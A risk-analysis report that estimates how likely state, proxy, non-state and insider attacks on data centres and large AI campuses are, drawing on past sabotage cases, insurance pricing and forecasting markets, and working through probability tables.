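| | Non-state actors | Proxies | States acting openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency in peacetime | About one attack a year worldwide | None proved at a data centre; dozens a year on other targets in Europe at the 2024 peak | None known |
| Frequency in war | Frequent attacks on infrastructure, none known on data centres | Unclear | At least eight data centres in 2026 |
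| Capability | Mostly fire and vandalism at one site | Mostly fire; occasionally explosives | Drones and missiles, at several sites and repeatedly |
| Highest severity level | 3, in 1969; 2 since 2025 | None recorded | 3 |
| Warning | Often none | Usually none | Rising tension or open threats, days to months ahead |

The figure of at least eight adds the three Yandex sites to CNN's five in the Gulf region. Non-state actors attacked one data centre in the same year, the building site in Amsterdam. The gap in attacks per site is much larger than eight to one, because the state strikes were confined to a few countries. Nobody has counted the data centres in those countries, but even if there were 1,000, eight strikes would be 8 per 1,000 site-years, around 90 times the non-state rate worldwide.

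That rate applies only during a war, and only to places the enemy can reach. Iran can hit Bahrain, for example, but has not struck Virginia. An American campus faces close to zero risk of open attack in an ordinary year, and a much higher risk in a war with China or Russia. Its yearly risk from states depends mostly on the chance of such a war, which cannot be estimated from past attacks on data centres.

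Open attacks by states usually come with more warning than arson. The first Iranian drones arrived only days after the war began, but the July strike followed four months of public threats, and Yandex had three days between the first attack on it and the one that shut its Vladimir site. A few days is enough to copy data and move some customers, but not to move a campus full of chips. Arsonists, whether paid or acting out of conviction, seldom give even that much notice, so operators have to rely on permanent security and on the police uncovering plots in advance.

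## Insiders as a source of physical sabotage

A data centre's employees and contractors are allowed on site, so much of its security does little to stop them. The list of attacks on computing sites since 1969 includes no proven insider, although the members of CLODO may have worked in data processing. This is only weak evidence that insiders rarely attack, because the list draws mainly on reports of extremism, which would miss a technician who wrecked equipment after a quarrel with a manager. Better-documented cases come from other industries, including two of the costliest, which were in nuclear power.

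### Four kinds of insider

An aggrieved insider has a dispute with the employer, for example over a dismissal, and usually has no link to any group or government. Bunn and Sagan report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that disgruntled workers caused many of the known incidents at nuclear facilities.

An ideological insider acts for a cause, sometimes in contact with a group that shares it. *The Enemy Within* (BaMaung, McIlhatton and colleagues, 2016) describes Rajib Karim, an IT employee at British Airways. In 2011 a British court convicted him of plotting to blow up an aircraft for al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen.

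Other insiders act because an outsider pays or threatens them. The outsider could be a criminal gang, an extremist group or an intelligence service. An intelligence service might approach a technician much as it recruits arsonists online.

A planted insider takes the job to misuse it. The alleged Telehouse plotters reportedly hoped to infiltrate their target, but no group is confirmed to have planted someone in a data centre. In remarks published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the terrorism researcher Thomas Hegghammer notes that there is little research on how serious terrorists are about using insiders against nuclear sites.

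An insider whom a government pays or plants counts as a state proxy, and an attack by an insider working for an extremist group counts as a non-state attack with inside help. This classification depends on the insider's motive, which investigators often can't establish.

### What the statistics count

Most insider statistics cover theft, fraud and mistakes. *Insider risk mitigation digital learning*, from the British security authority NPSA, separates sabotage from theft of information, fraud, violence and giving access to unauthorised people, but its sabotage category also includes electronic damage, such as deleting a database.

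Carnegie Mellon University has collected more than 3,000 insider cases since 2001, all of which ended in a conviction or a finding of liability. *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) lists the five most common methods of sabotage in the collection. None of them is physical, and the fifth appears in 35 cases. If the researchers recorded physical damage as a method, it appeared in at most 35 cases, which is about 1% of the collection or under 3% of the 1,314 cases they sorted by type.

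The collection has little information about who recruits saboteurs. The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) covers about 1,100 of the insiders and finds that outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of them (14%). Most of the recruiters were probably after money, since the cases include a lot of fraud and exclude espionage. Of the 51 insiders who showed signs of being disgruntled, 34 had sabotaged computer systems, so grievance seems to matter much more for sabotage than for other insider crimes.

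Grievance is still a poor predictor of who will attack. BaMaung and colleagues cite one study in which nine out of ten insider attackers had serious problems at work beforehand, and another which concluded that the vast majority of disgruntled staff never attack. Both can be true because far more staff have grievances than attack, just as far more people post threats online than carry them out.

Carnegie Mellon's definition of an insider includes people who used to have access. The *Insider Threat Study* (2005), which the university carried out with the US Secret Service, found that most insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure were former employees. A former employee may still be able to log in remotely, but to damage equipment by hand they would have to get into the building like any other intruder. Under the definition used here, former employees are outsiders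 who know the site well.

Surveys of operators don't give a rate either. According to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), more than half of the professionals in a survey by AFCOM, an industry association, named human threats as the biggest security risk to their infrastructure. The figure covers both internal and external threats, and it reflects respondents' concerns, not recorded incidents.

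In January 2026, Pool Re judged it a "realistic possibility" that staff at British data centres could pose an insider threat. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, the phrase means a chance of 40% to 54%. Pool Re was concerned that staff might let in people with terrorist intent, that staff at sites shared by several companies might access or damage another company's data, and that hostile actors might see staff as a way in.

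The 40% to 54% range is the probability that staff *could* pose a threat, not the probability of an incident, and it specifies no time period or number of sites. Pool Re cites no case of a data-centre employee doing any of these things, and the second need not involve physical damage. The assessment is a reasonable basis for vetting staff but not for estimating how often incidents happen.

### Prosecutions for physical damage

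A few insiders have physically damaged communications or computer equipment. The clearest case is from September 2014, when a contractor who had recently learned that his employer was transferring him to Hawaii set fire to communications equipment at an air-traffic control centre near Chicago. He was later sentenced to twelve and a half years in prison. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and the centre took 17 days to return to full service. A data centre that stayed out of service for as long would reach level 3.

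A weaker source, the security company NCC Group's paper *Insider threat*, mentions an employee who spent three years damaging computer systems by hand after the employer refused a pay rise. Industrial disputes can also lead to clusters of damage. During a strike in 2011, the American telephone company Verizon reported dozens of acts of sabotage against its network, but its report doesn't prove that its workers were responsible.

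Nobody appears to have compiled prosecutions for insider sabotage of data centres, and an employer that wants to avoid publicity may simply dismiss the person responsible. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Risks to US Critical Infrastructure from Insider Threat* (2013) noted the lack of reliable data on insider attacks across infrastructure in general.

Physical sabotage may also be rare because many insiders can disrupt operations electronically, without having to break equipment. BaMaung and colleagues describe a telecommunications employee who was told to resign and then sabotaged the company's IT systems, blocking emergency calls in four cities.

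### Koeberg, 1982

Four bombs exploded at the nearly completed Koeberg nuclear power station near Cape Town on 18 and 19 December 1982. The blasts hurt nobody and released no radioactive material. The African National Congress (ANC), then a banned movement fighting apartheid, claimed responsibility the same weekend.

The bomber, Rodney Wilkinson, worked for a contractor on the site. He had taken the job because he was short of money, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *South African who attacked a nuclear plant is a hero*. He later approached the ANC himself, and *Nuclear terrorism in Africa* (van Wyk, 2015) describes how he went back to the job after agreeing to carry out the attack. He therefore began as an ideological insider and became nearly a planted one when he returned.

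The Soviet Union armed the ANC and trained some of its fighters, but there is no evidence that it directed or paid for the bombing. This was therefore a non-state attack with inside help. The authorities did not identify Wilkinson at the time. A newspaper named him in 1995, and South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission granted him amnesty in 1999.

The cost is uncertain. Van Wyk gives R450–500 million, a figure that first appeared in a newspaper within days of the blasts, before anyone could have assessed the damage properly. The newspaper's headline was about the cost of the delay, so the figure may include more than repairs. The Center for Public Integrity gives $519 million. A rand was then worth slightly less than a dollar, so the two figures roughly agree, but both may come from the same early guess. The first estimates of the delay were about ten months, and later reports put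 it at 18.

### Doel, 2014

On 5 August 2014 somebody deliberately caused a fault that badly damaged the steam turbine of the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium. The reactor shut down automatically, and the damage was in the non-nuclear part of the plant. The reactor restarted 136 days later, on 19 December, according to *Doel 4*, a page by its operator, Electrabel.

VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism* put the repairs at €30 million. Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014) reported that the outage could cost Electrabel €40 million a month in lost income. At that rate, the four-and-a-half-month outage would have cost about €180 million, six times the repair bill. As at Tesla's factory in Grünheide, the lost production cost far more than the broken equipment.

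World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014) reported within a week of the sabotage at Doel 4 that Belgian regulators suspected a worker. Investigators eventually concluded that the culprit was an employee or subcontractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area, according to The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion*. The investigating magistrate closed the inquiry after seven years without charging anyone, and left federal prosecutors to decide whether the evidence against certain people justified a trial. Electrabel says the investigation did not identify the person responsible.

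The motive therefore remains unknown. The saboteur could have been a disgruntled technician, an opponent of nuclear power, or someone working for a criminal group or a foreign government. An analyst estimating how often any one of these types of saboteur attacks has to exclude Doel or guess who was responsible.

### How far the comparison carries

Koeberg and Doel are useful comparisons because a nuclear plant, like an AI campus, is a single expensive site that loses a lot of money when it stops. Doel 4 produces about one gigawatt, roughly as much as one of the five largest AI sites can draw. Shutting down the largest campus for 136 days would remove about 560,000 H100-equivalent-years of computing, or 1.2% of the world's yearly total.

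A complete shutdown of that length is unlikely, however, because a campus spreads its chips over several large buildings, whereas a reactor usually depends on one or two turbines. If an insider put one building in five out of action for 136 days, the campus would lose about 110,000 H100-equivalent-years of computing, slightly less than in a month's outage of the whole campus.

The number of people on site also differs. A nuclear plant has hundreds of permanent staff and brings in many more contractors for maintenance, while an ordinary data centre may have only a handful of people on site at any time. Suppose, as a rough assumption, that the world has had 200 nuclear power sites on average since 1980. Two serious cases in 45 years would then give a rate of

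2 ÷ 9,000 ≈ 0.0002 per site-year,

or about 0.2 per 1,000 sites a year. If that rate held for the 11,102 sites in Data Center Map, insiders would have caused four or five outages or delays lasting months between January 2025 and November 2026. None is known. There is only about a 1% chance of that if the rates were equal, unless operators passed off sabotage as equipment failure. The rate per site must be lower at ordinary data centres, and the most likely reason is that they employ fewer people.

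A South African minister blamed the difficulty of securing the Koeberg nuclear plant during construction on the roughly 5,000 people then working there. Large AI campuses can also have thousands of builders, who come from many subcontractors and often stay for only a few months. Contractors remain a potential insider threat after a site opens. Bloomberg Government reports that one services company works for 80% of the world's data-centre operators.

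An 18-month delay like Koeberg's would be very expensive for the owner but might not reduce computing capacity much, because the chips meant for the site could go elsewhere if another building had enough power. Most builders also leave before the chips are running at full capacity, although companies often open a campus in stages and keep building next to working machines.

A rate per worker allows for these differences better than a rate per site. The inputs below are guesses, apart from the two cases and the 99 large AI sites that Epoch AI tracks:

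- Nuclear sites have had about 1,000 workers each on average, or nine million worker-years since 1980. Two cases give one for every 4.5 million worker-years.
- The 99 AI sites have about 300 operating staff each, or 30,000 people. At the nuclear rate, one of them would seriously sabotage a site about once every 150 years.
- If half of the sites also have 2,000 builders each, the workforce rises to 130,000 and the interval falls to about 35 years.

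That is a yearly chance of roughly 0.7% to 3% of serious insider sabotage somewhere among the 99 sites. The true uncertainty is far wider, because two cases are consistent with a rate anywhere from about once a decade to less than once in a thousand years. The estimate could be too low because nuclear operators now vet workers more strictly than most data-centre operators probably do, and because some nuclear cases must be missing from the count. It could be too high because the Koeberg sabotage happened during an armed struggle against a government that denied most of its people the vote.

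### Insiders and outside attackers compared

Outsiders attacked two data centres between January 2025 and November 2026, and no insider is known to have attacked any. If insiders attacked more than 0.14 times per 1,000 site-years, the chance of seeing no cases in the roughly 21,000 site-years covered would be below 5%, so 0.14 is a reasonable upper limit on their rate. That limit is higher than the 0.09 recorded for outsiders, so we can't tell from the record which group attacks more often. The limit would be higher still if small acts of insider sabotage go unreported, as they probably do.

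Insiders probably succeed more often, because one with a private grievance may need no weapons or accomplices, which makes a tip-off less likely. A success rate of 80% to 95%, the range estimated earlier for property sabotage, seems reasonable. The sabotage at Koeberg and Doel succeeded, but two successes out of two would be unsurprising even if the true rate were only 25%, and failed attempts attract much less attention. Police do catch some insiders before they act, as in the British Airways case, and they can trace the contacts of a paid or recruited insider.

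The best-supported difference between insider and outsider attacks is the amount of damage. The Center for Public Integrity describes three of the attacks that outsiders made on nuclear plants under construction in the 1970s and 1980s. Fifteen guerrillas stormed the Atucha site in Argentina in 1973 and left after painting slogans. An activist fired rockets at the Superphénix reactor in France in 1982 and did minor damage. Basque separatists bombed the Lemoniz plant in Spain in 1978 and 1979, killing three workers and causing millions of dollars of damage. None of these attacks cost nearly as much as the insider bombing at Koeberg, which probably cost hundreds of millions. But Spain eventually abandoned Lemoniz, so the outsiders' campaign there may have achieved more than the single bombing at Koeberg. It is also unclear whether workers helped the Basque bombers.

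| | Insiders | Outside attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks on data centres, January 2025 to November 2026 | None | Two |
| Attacks per 1,000 site-years that the record allows | 0 to 0.14 | 0.01 to 0.34 |
| Share of attempts that get through | Perhaps 80% to 95% | About 72% |
| Most expensive nuclear case | Koeberg, about $500 million | Lemoniz, millions of dollars before Spain abandoned the plant |
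| Typical damage at data centres | Unknown | Small fires and vandalism |

Insiders therefore add little to the expected number of attacks but could add a lot to the chance of a long outage at one site. They add much less to the chance of level 4, because one aggrieved technician can't disable several of the largest sites at once, and a group or government that placed people at several campuses would have to keep all of them from being detected.

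## The estimate, worked through

There is about a 57% chance that non-state attackers will damage a data centre somewhere in the world within the next year, compared with about a 0.16% chance of an attack that removes a large share of frontier AI compute for a month. The first figure comes mostly from counting past attacks, while the second relies mostly on judgement because nobody has carried out such an attack.

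### Turning a count into a chance

If attacks happen at a steady average rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−λt), which extends the single-year formula used earlier.

The obvious way to find the rate is to divide the number of past events by the years observed. That fails when nothing has happened yet, because zero events in 20 years would give a rate of zero, and things that have never happened sometimes do. A standard fix, which goes back to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, is to add half an event:

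**rate = (past events + 0.5) ÷ years observed**

With no level 4 event in 20 years, the estimated rate is 0.5 ÷ 20 = 2.5% a year. The chance of at least one next year is about 2.4%, slightly below the rate because 20 years without an event are compatible with many different rates, and the calculation averages over them. After n events in T years, the chance of at least one in the next t years is 1 − (T / (T + t))^(n + ½).

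With no events to count, the answer depends entirely on the choice of period:

| Quiet period | Reason for choosing it | Chance of a level 4 event next year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Frontier compute has existed at roughly its present scale | 13% |
| 10 years | A round number | 4.7% |
| 20 years | A round number | 2.4% |
| 58 years | The list of attacks on computing sites starts in 1969 | 0.9% |

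The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of about 15, although they estimate the same probability. The 13% can't be right, because every level 4 event is also a level 3 event, and the chance of level 3 turns out to be far below 13%. The half-event rule gives a sensible starting point for ordinary attacks, but at level 4 it doesn't account for how hard it would be to disable several campuses at once.

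### Levels 1 and 2

Non-state actors have attacked two data centres since January 2025, at Meudon (level 2) and Amsterdam (level 1), and none from 1990 to 2024. The central case starts from January 2020, when the current wave of extremist attacks on infrastructure began. The low case starts from 2007 and assumes the wave is ending. The high case starts from 2025.

The starting rates then need three corrections.

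**Growth in sites.** The United States had more than 3,000 operating data centres and more than 1,500 in development in early 2026. If companies finish them all within four years, the number of operating sites will grow by about 11% a year. The midpoint of the central period is four years before the midpoint of the coming year, so the central case multiplies the rate by 1.5. Computing capacity grows faster than the number of sites. *Data Centres at the Core* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clyde & Co, puts its growth in the main US markets at 26% in 2023 and 34% in 2024. The high case assumes 25% growth a year, but from a more recent starting point, which gives a factor of 1.4. The low case has no correction, because the number of violent people may not depend on the number of buildings.

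**Hostility.** Both attacks came in the last 13 months of the 83-month central period. At a steady rate, that would happen only about 2% of the time, so the current rate is probably higher than the average. Other evidence also suggests a rise, but a smaller one. According to WaterISAC's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the U.S*, a summary for water utilities, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted 39 extremist attacks and 35 disrupted plots in the United States in 2025, 27% more than in 2024. ACLED's *United States and Canada Overview* (2026), from an organisation that tracks political violence, describes the Indianapolis shooting as a sign of a growing risk that could extend to sabotage of data centres. The central case doubles the rate. The high case also doubles it, which would require hostility to double again from its level in 2025 and 2026.

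Lawful opposition is a poor basis for this correction. Gizmodo's *75 Data Center Projects Were Disrupted in the First Quarter of 2026* reports that local opponents disrupted as many projects in that quarter as in all of 2025, but success through hearings and lawsuits could just as easily reduce violence as increase it.

**Missed incidents.** GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, finds that most anti-technology attacks are low-profile and often go unnoticed. The central and high cases assume that half of all attacks and a third of damaging attacks go unrecorded.

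| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years observed, to November 2026 | 19.92 | 6.92 | 1.92 |
| Level 1 starting rate, 2.5 ÷ years | 0.13 | 0.36 | 1.30 |
| Level 2 starting rate, 1.5 ÷ years | 0.075 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Growth in sites | × 1 | × 1.5 | × 1.4 |
| Hostility | × 1 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Missed incidents, level 1 | × 1 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Missed incidents, level 2 | × 1 | × 1.5 | × 1.5 |
| **Level 1 attacks a year, worldwide** | **0.13** | **2.2** | **7.3** |
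| **Level 2 attacks a year, worldwide** | **0.075** | **0.98** | **3.3** |

The high figure of about seven attacks a year is conceivable, since a movement as active as the American environmental wave of the 1990s would nearly reach it if it concentrated on data centres.

In the central case, 45% of attacks do damage. This is near the bottom of the 40% to 85% range from the record of past attacks, because the correction for missed incidents mostly adds incidents that did no damage.

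### Level 3

Only one of the 20 damaging attacks since 1969, the fire in Montreal, is known to have closed a site for more than a week. Adding half an event to each group, much as for the rate, gives (1 + 0.5) ÷ (20 + 1), or about 7%. The low and central cases halve this to 3.6% because both recent attacks hit buildings with no working computers. The high case uses the full 7%.

The missed incidents are nearly all small, so they should not count here. Without them, the central rate of damaging attacks is 0.65 a year, and

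0.65 × 3.6% ≈ 2.3% a year.

As a rough check, the half-event rule counts the absence of any level 3 attack since 2007 as half an attack, which gives 0.5 ÷ 19.92 ≈ 2.5% a year. This different method produces almost the same figure. The low case is 0.3% a year and the high case is 16%.

### Level 4

A tenth is a reasonable threshold for a "large share" of frontier compute. Even the largest campus probably falls short of that, so an attacker would have to shut down at least two campuses for the same month. The people most likely to try this are ambitious plotters like Seth Pendley, not arsonists.

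In the central case there are about 1.1 recorded attacks a year. About 72% of attempts get through, which implies about 1.5 attempts a year. If 30% of those are ambitious plots, there are 0.45 such plots a year. The remaining steps are guesses, apart from the share that gets through.

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious plots a year | 0.05 | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| Share aimed at one of the largest AI campuses | 5% | 10% | 25% |
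| Share that gets through | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Chance of stopping the whole campus for a month | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Chance that enough other campuses also stop | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| **Result per year** | **1 in 5 million** | **0.003%** | **0.3%** |

Multiplying five guesses usually gives too low a figure for rare disasters. A group able to disable one campus is much more likely than average to be able to disable another, and the guesses could miss some new weapon or shared weakness altogether. One way to allow for this is to assume a small chance that the whole chain is wrong and that the half-event figure of 2.5% is right instead. If that chance is one in fifty, the central estimate becomes

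0.98 × 0.003% + 0.02 × 2.5% ≈ 0.05% a year.

Allowing a one-in-ten chance that the model is wrong, the high estimate becomes 0.5%. The low estimate doesn't include this allowance. Almost all of the central estimate therefore comes from doubt about the model, and anyone who trusts the model more would get a much lower number.

### The United States

About 37% of the sites in Data Center Map are in the United States, but neither recent attack happened there. Applying the half-event rule to the United States alone gives 0.5 ÷ 6.92 ≈ 0.07 attacks a year, or 20% of the worldwide starting rate. The true US share of attacks is probably between 20% and 37%, so the central case uses 30%, the low case 20% and the high case 40%. The share should be larger at level 4 because most large AI sites are American, so all three cases use two-thirds at that level.

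### The chances

The last column in each table gives a quarter of the weight to the low case, half to the central case and a quarter to the high case. The weights are a judgement.

Chance of at least one non-state attack in the next year:

| Level | Where | Low | Central | High | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | World | 12% | 89% | over 99% | 72% |
| 1 | United States | 2% | 48% | 95% | 48% |
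| 2 | World | 7% | 62% | 96% | 57% |
| 2 | United States | 1.5% | 25% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | World | 0.3% | 2.3% | 14% | 5% |
| 3 | United States | 0.05% | 0.7% | 6% | 2% |
| 4 | World | under 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.16% |
| 4 | United States | under 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.3% | 0.10% |

Chance of at least one in the next five years:

| Level | Where | Low | Central | High | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
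| 1 | World | 47% | over 99% | over 99% | 87% |
| 1 | United States | 12% | 96% | over 99% | 76% |
| 2 | World | 31% | 99% | over 99% | 82% |
| 2 | United States | 7% | 77% | over 99% | 65% |
| 3 | World | 1.3% | 11% | 54% | 19% |
| 3 | United States | 0.3% | 3.4% | 27% | 8.5% |
| 4 | World | under 0.001% | 0.3% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | United States | under 0.001% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 0.5% |

The weighted column is the better forecast because attacks come in waves. The central case gives a 99% chance of a damaging attack within five years, but only if the present hostility lasts that long. The environmental wave collapsed within a few years, and the weighted figure of 82% allows for a similar collapse. At levels 3 and 4, weighting raises the estimates instead, because most of the probability comes from the possibility that the wave grows. The five-year figures hold each rate constant, so they leave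 out further growth in the number of sites, which would raise them.

### Which assumption matters most

At level 2 the choice of starting period matters most. The table changes one input of the central case at a time.

| Change to the central case | Chance of a level 2 attack next year |
|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| Start from 2025 | 97% |
| Start from 2007 | 29% |
| Treat the Meudon fire as a proxy's work | 28% |
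| No increase in hostility | 39% |
| No growth in sites | 48% |
| No missed incidents | 48% |

There is so little evidence that the attribution of one fire affects the estimate nearly as much as 13 extra years of data. If German or French police solved a few more arson cases, the estimate could change more than it would from any refinement of the arithmetic. At level 4, the most important assumption is the one-in-fifty chance that the chain is wrong, because the central estimate is almost proportional to it.

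### One site and one campus

Dividing the central worldwide rate by the 11,102 sites in Data Center Map implies that an average site would be attacked about once in 5,000 years and suffer a damaging attack about once in 11,000. Even in the high case, a damaging attack would happen only about once in 3,400 years. An ordinary data centre's own batteries are a far greater risk to it.

For a prominent AI campus, the calculation needs the share of attacks that such places attract. The 99 large AI sites that Epoch AI tracks are about 0.9% of the world's data centres. If they draw 20% of all attacks, because they are famous and unpopular, each faces

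2.2 × 20% ÷ 99 ≈ 0.4% a year,

or about 22 times the average site's risk. Over five years that is a chance of about 2%. The figure for a damaging attack is 0.2% a year. If the 99 sites draw only 5% of attacks, the yearly risk of any attack falls to 0.1%, and if they draw half, it rises to 1.1%.

The record of these sites weakly supports the central figure. No recorded attack since January 2025 is known to have hit one of them. If there were about 70 sites on average over those 23 months, they had about 134 site-years of exposure, and the half-event rule gives 0.5 ÷ 134, or about 0.4% a year per site.

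The risk at each campus is small, but it adds up across all 99. In the central case, there is a 35% chance that somebody attacks at least one campus in the next year and an 18% chance that somebody damages one. The chance that an attack closes one for more than a week is about 0.5%. That is lower than the 0.7% to 3% estimated for serious insider sabotage at the same sites, although both estimates are so uncertain that the order could be wrong.

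### Expected loss of compute

The same rates give the average amount of computing lost each year. If a level 3 attack on a large AI site causes the same loss as a 30-day outage at an average one, about 20,000 H100-equivalent-years, then level 3 attacks add 0.5% × 20,000, or roughly 90, to the yearly average. A level 4 event that stopped the five largest campuses for a month would cause a loss of about 395,000 H100-equivalent-years, and at 0.05% a year it adds roughly 210. If one in ten of the smaller damaging attacks on these sites stopped a site for a day, those attacks would add about 13.

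The total is roughly 300 H100-equivalent-years, or 0.0007% of what the world's AI chips can do in a year. That is about three minutes of their combined work, or about 40 minutes in the high case. About two-thirds of the central total comes from an event with a one in 2,000 chance, so few actual years would come close to the average. The total would be several times larger if attackers destroyed chips as well as the power supply.

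### Pool Re's probability scale

Three outside sources offer some check on these figures. Pool Re judges it a "realistic possibility", or 40% to 54%, that terrorists could have the intent to attack British data centres, and gives the same rating to their capability for a sophisticated attack. Somebody can have the intent for years without acting, so these ratings, like Pool Re's rating of insiders, are not estimates of the chance of an attack. If Britain had a twentieth of the world's sites, the central rate would imply about a 10% chance of at least one attack there next year.

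Pool Re also thinks it highly likely (76% to 90%) that any attack on a British data centre would come from an individual or small cell using simple methods. In the central case, property sabotage makes up 70% of attempts but about 88% of those that get through, since police stop a larger share of the ambitious plots. The two estimates agree well, but partly because they rest on the same few cases.

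### Insurance prices

Insurers risk their own money on these events and don't appear worried. *Buyer's Market* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that the average price of terrorism cover in the United States fell by 10.4% in the last quarter of 2025. The broker Willis told Hemenway that US capacity for standalone terrorism cover had passed $2 billion and that no terrorist loss had moved the American market in 25 years. For data centres, Lockton's *Data Centre Market Update* (2026) reports that conditions favour buyers and that new insurers are entering the market.

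The level of insurance prices would be more informative than their trend. As an invented example, suppose an insurer charges $50 a year for each $1 million of cover, or 0.005% of the value insured. In the central case, a prominent AI campus has about a 0.2% yearly chance of a damaging attack. The premium would then cover the expected loss as long as an average attack destroyed less than 2.5% of the site's value. On a $20 billion campus, that is $500 million, far more damage than arsonists have ever done to a data centre. Even cheap insurance would therefore be compatible with the central estimate, and only a very low price would be evidence about the likelihood of smaller attacks.

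Low prices are also weak evidence about the largest losses, because insurers carry only part of them. Actuarial Post's *Insurance market remains resilient as terrorism risk evolves* puts the cover available for a single risk at $1 billion to $4 billion, while the largest campuses cost tens of billions. The US government backs private insurers under a programme that expires at the end of 2027, though Hemenway reports that few in the industry expect Congress to let it lapse.

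Swiss Re's *Insuring AI* (2026) explains that lenders want cover for the whole cost of building a data centre, although the largest loss insurers consider probable is much lower. The insurers' lower estimate fits the view that non-state attackers are very unlikely to destroy a whole campus. But the insurers' scenarios include fires and storms as well as attacks, and insurers have little experience to go on. RMS, a catastrophe-modelling company, noted in an older paper that the short historical record of terrorism has made insurers cautious about pricing it.

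### Forecasting markets

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on questions about the future. Its most useful market for this estimate is *Will a data centre hosting AI be physically attacked*. The market resolves yes if, before the end of 2029, someone attacks such a data centre to limit the risks of AI and the attack causes more than a day of downtime, destroys hardware or does damage that costs more than $50,000 to repair. That threshold is close to level 2. In October 2025 the market stood at 25%, or about 7% a year.

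The central case gives 0.2 damaging attacks a year on large AI sites. If half of the attackers want to limit the risks of AI, the chance of an attack with that motive is 10% a year, or 34% over the same period. The market defines these risks broadly enough to include lost jobs and privacy. The 34% is close to the market's figure, given that 17 people had traded.

The other markets show how much a question's wording matters. In April 2026 traders gave 89% to Manifold's *Will any data center be attacked to oppose AI development by 2030?*, even though its creator had ruled out minor vandalism and a lone person shooting at a building. American and Israeli forces had just hit a computing centre at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, and traders were arguing in the comments about whether an act of war counted as opposing AI development, so most of the 89% probably reflects the chance of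 attacks by states.

The Manifold market *Will we actually see someone bomb an AI datacenter before 2027?* (2026), which counts attacks by states but not arson, stood at 7% in June. Only three people had traded on it, so the price is weak evidence.

Play-money prices can also be plainly too high. Manifold's market *Will there be a terrorist attack against OpenAI before 2027?* rose from 17% in December 2025 to 26% in April 2026, the month of the attack on Sam Altman's home. It resolves yes only if an organised terrorist operation kills at least one OpenAI employee. No attack on the AI industry had come close to that, and 26% is a very high chance for something so specific within nine months. The markets are therefore a reasonable check for tenfold errors, but not for smaller ones.

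### When attackers adapt

Some risk analysts think calculations like these can do more harm than good. Their formula, which comes from engineering, multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by its consequences. Barry Ezell and colleagues defended its use for terrorism in 2010, arguing that judging the probability of an attack is not fundamentally different from judging that of a flood or a mechanical failure. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that it is fundamentally different, because a terrorist can gather information before deciding what to do.

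One of their examples involves two possible attacks. Both sides know that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an unprotected target. The defender can protect heavily against one, which saves 900,000 lives, or partly against both, which saves 800,000 whichever attack happens. A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, so the defender should protect heavily against B.

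But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker uses B. Otherwise the attacker switches to A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Protecting only against B now saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while protecting partly against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. Relying on the best guess about the attacker therefore led to the worse decision, even though the defender's probabilities were accurate.

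Past success rates can mislead in a similar way. In another of their invented examples, type B attacks succeed about twice as often as type A among both skilled and unskilled attackers. But overall, A has succeeded 46% of the time and B only 11%, because skilled attackers have nearly always chosen A and unskilled ones B. A defender who blocked A would push the skilled attackers towards the more dangerous option. The 72% of attempts assumed to get through at data centres is a similar average, mixing arsonists with ambitious plotters. It would be wrong if better security changed which attackers tried which attacks.

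Publishing an estimate can also change the behaviour it predicts. Attackers may avoid the option that experts rank as most likely, which makes the ranking wrong, or pick the one that experts rate most likely to succeed, which makes the prediction come true. In a rejoinder, Brown and Cox wrote that judged probabilities may be "worse than useless when the attacker knows things our analysts do not".

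These objections are serious at levels 3 and 4, because anyone capable of disabling several campuses would study them carefully and know more about the chance of success than any outsider. The estimates for those levels should not be used to decide which campus to protect or how. The objections are much weaker at levels 1 and 2, where the estimate is a count of what angry people have done, including how they adapted. An arsonist who picks a building site because it is unguarded is already in the data. The rates also don't identify vulnerable sites, so they give a potential attacker nothing to exploit.

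The main reply is that people have to set priorities anyway, and rough ranges are often enough for that. At level 2 the low and high rates differ by a factor of more than 40, which is very imprecise by engineering standards. But the central chance of level 2 is about a thousand times that of level 4, so even with large errors level 2 would still be more likely. Brown and Cox themselves suggest working with a set of plausible probabilities and choosing an option that performs tolerably under all of them. A low, central and high case is a crude version of such a set.

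The practical advice is to spend less effort guessing where attackers will strike and more on making systems recover quickly. For AI compute, that would mean keeping checkpoints at another site, holding spare equipment and spreading chips over more locations. These measures also help against accidental fires, insiders and missiles, so they are worth paying for even if the estimate of non-state attacks is badly wrong.

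### Ranking the four kinds of attacker

The half-event rule also gives rough peacetime rates for the other attackers. No state is known to have openly attacked a data centre in peacetime since 2007, which gives about 0.03 attacks a year. No proxy attack has been proven since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, which gives about 0.1 a year, but a decision by a few officials could raise that to one a year in Europe. No insider attack is known in about 21,000 site-years, which gives about 0.3 a year worldwide, though a rate of 1.5 would also be consistent with the record.

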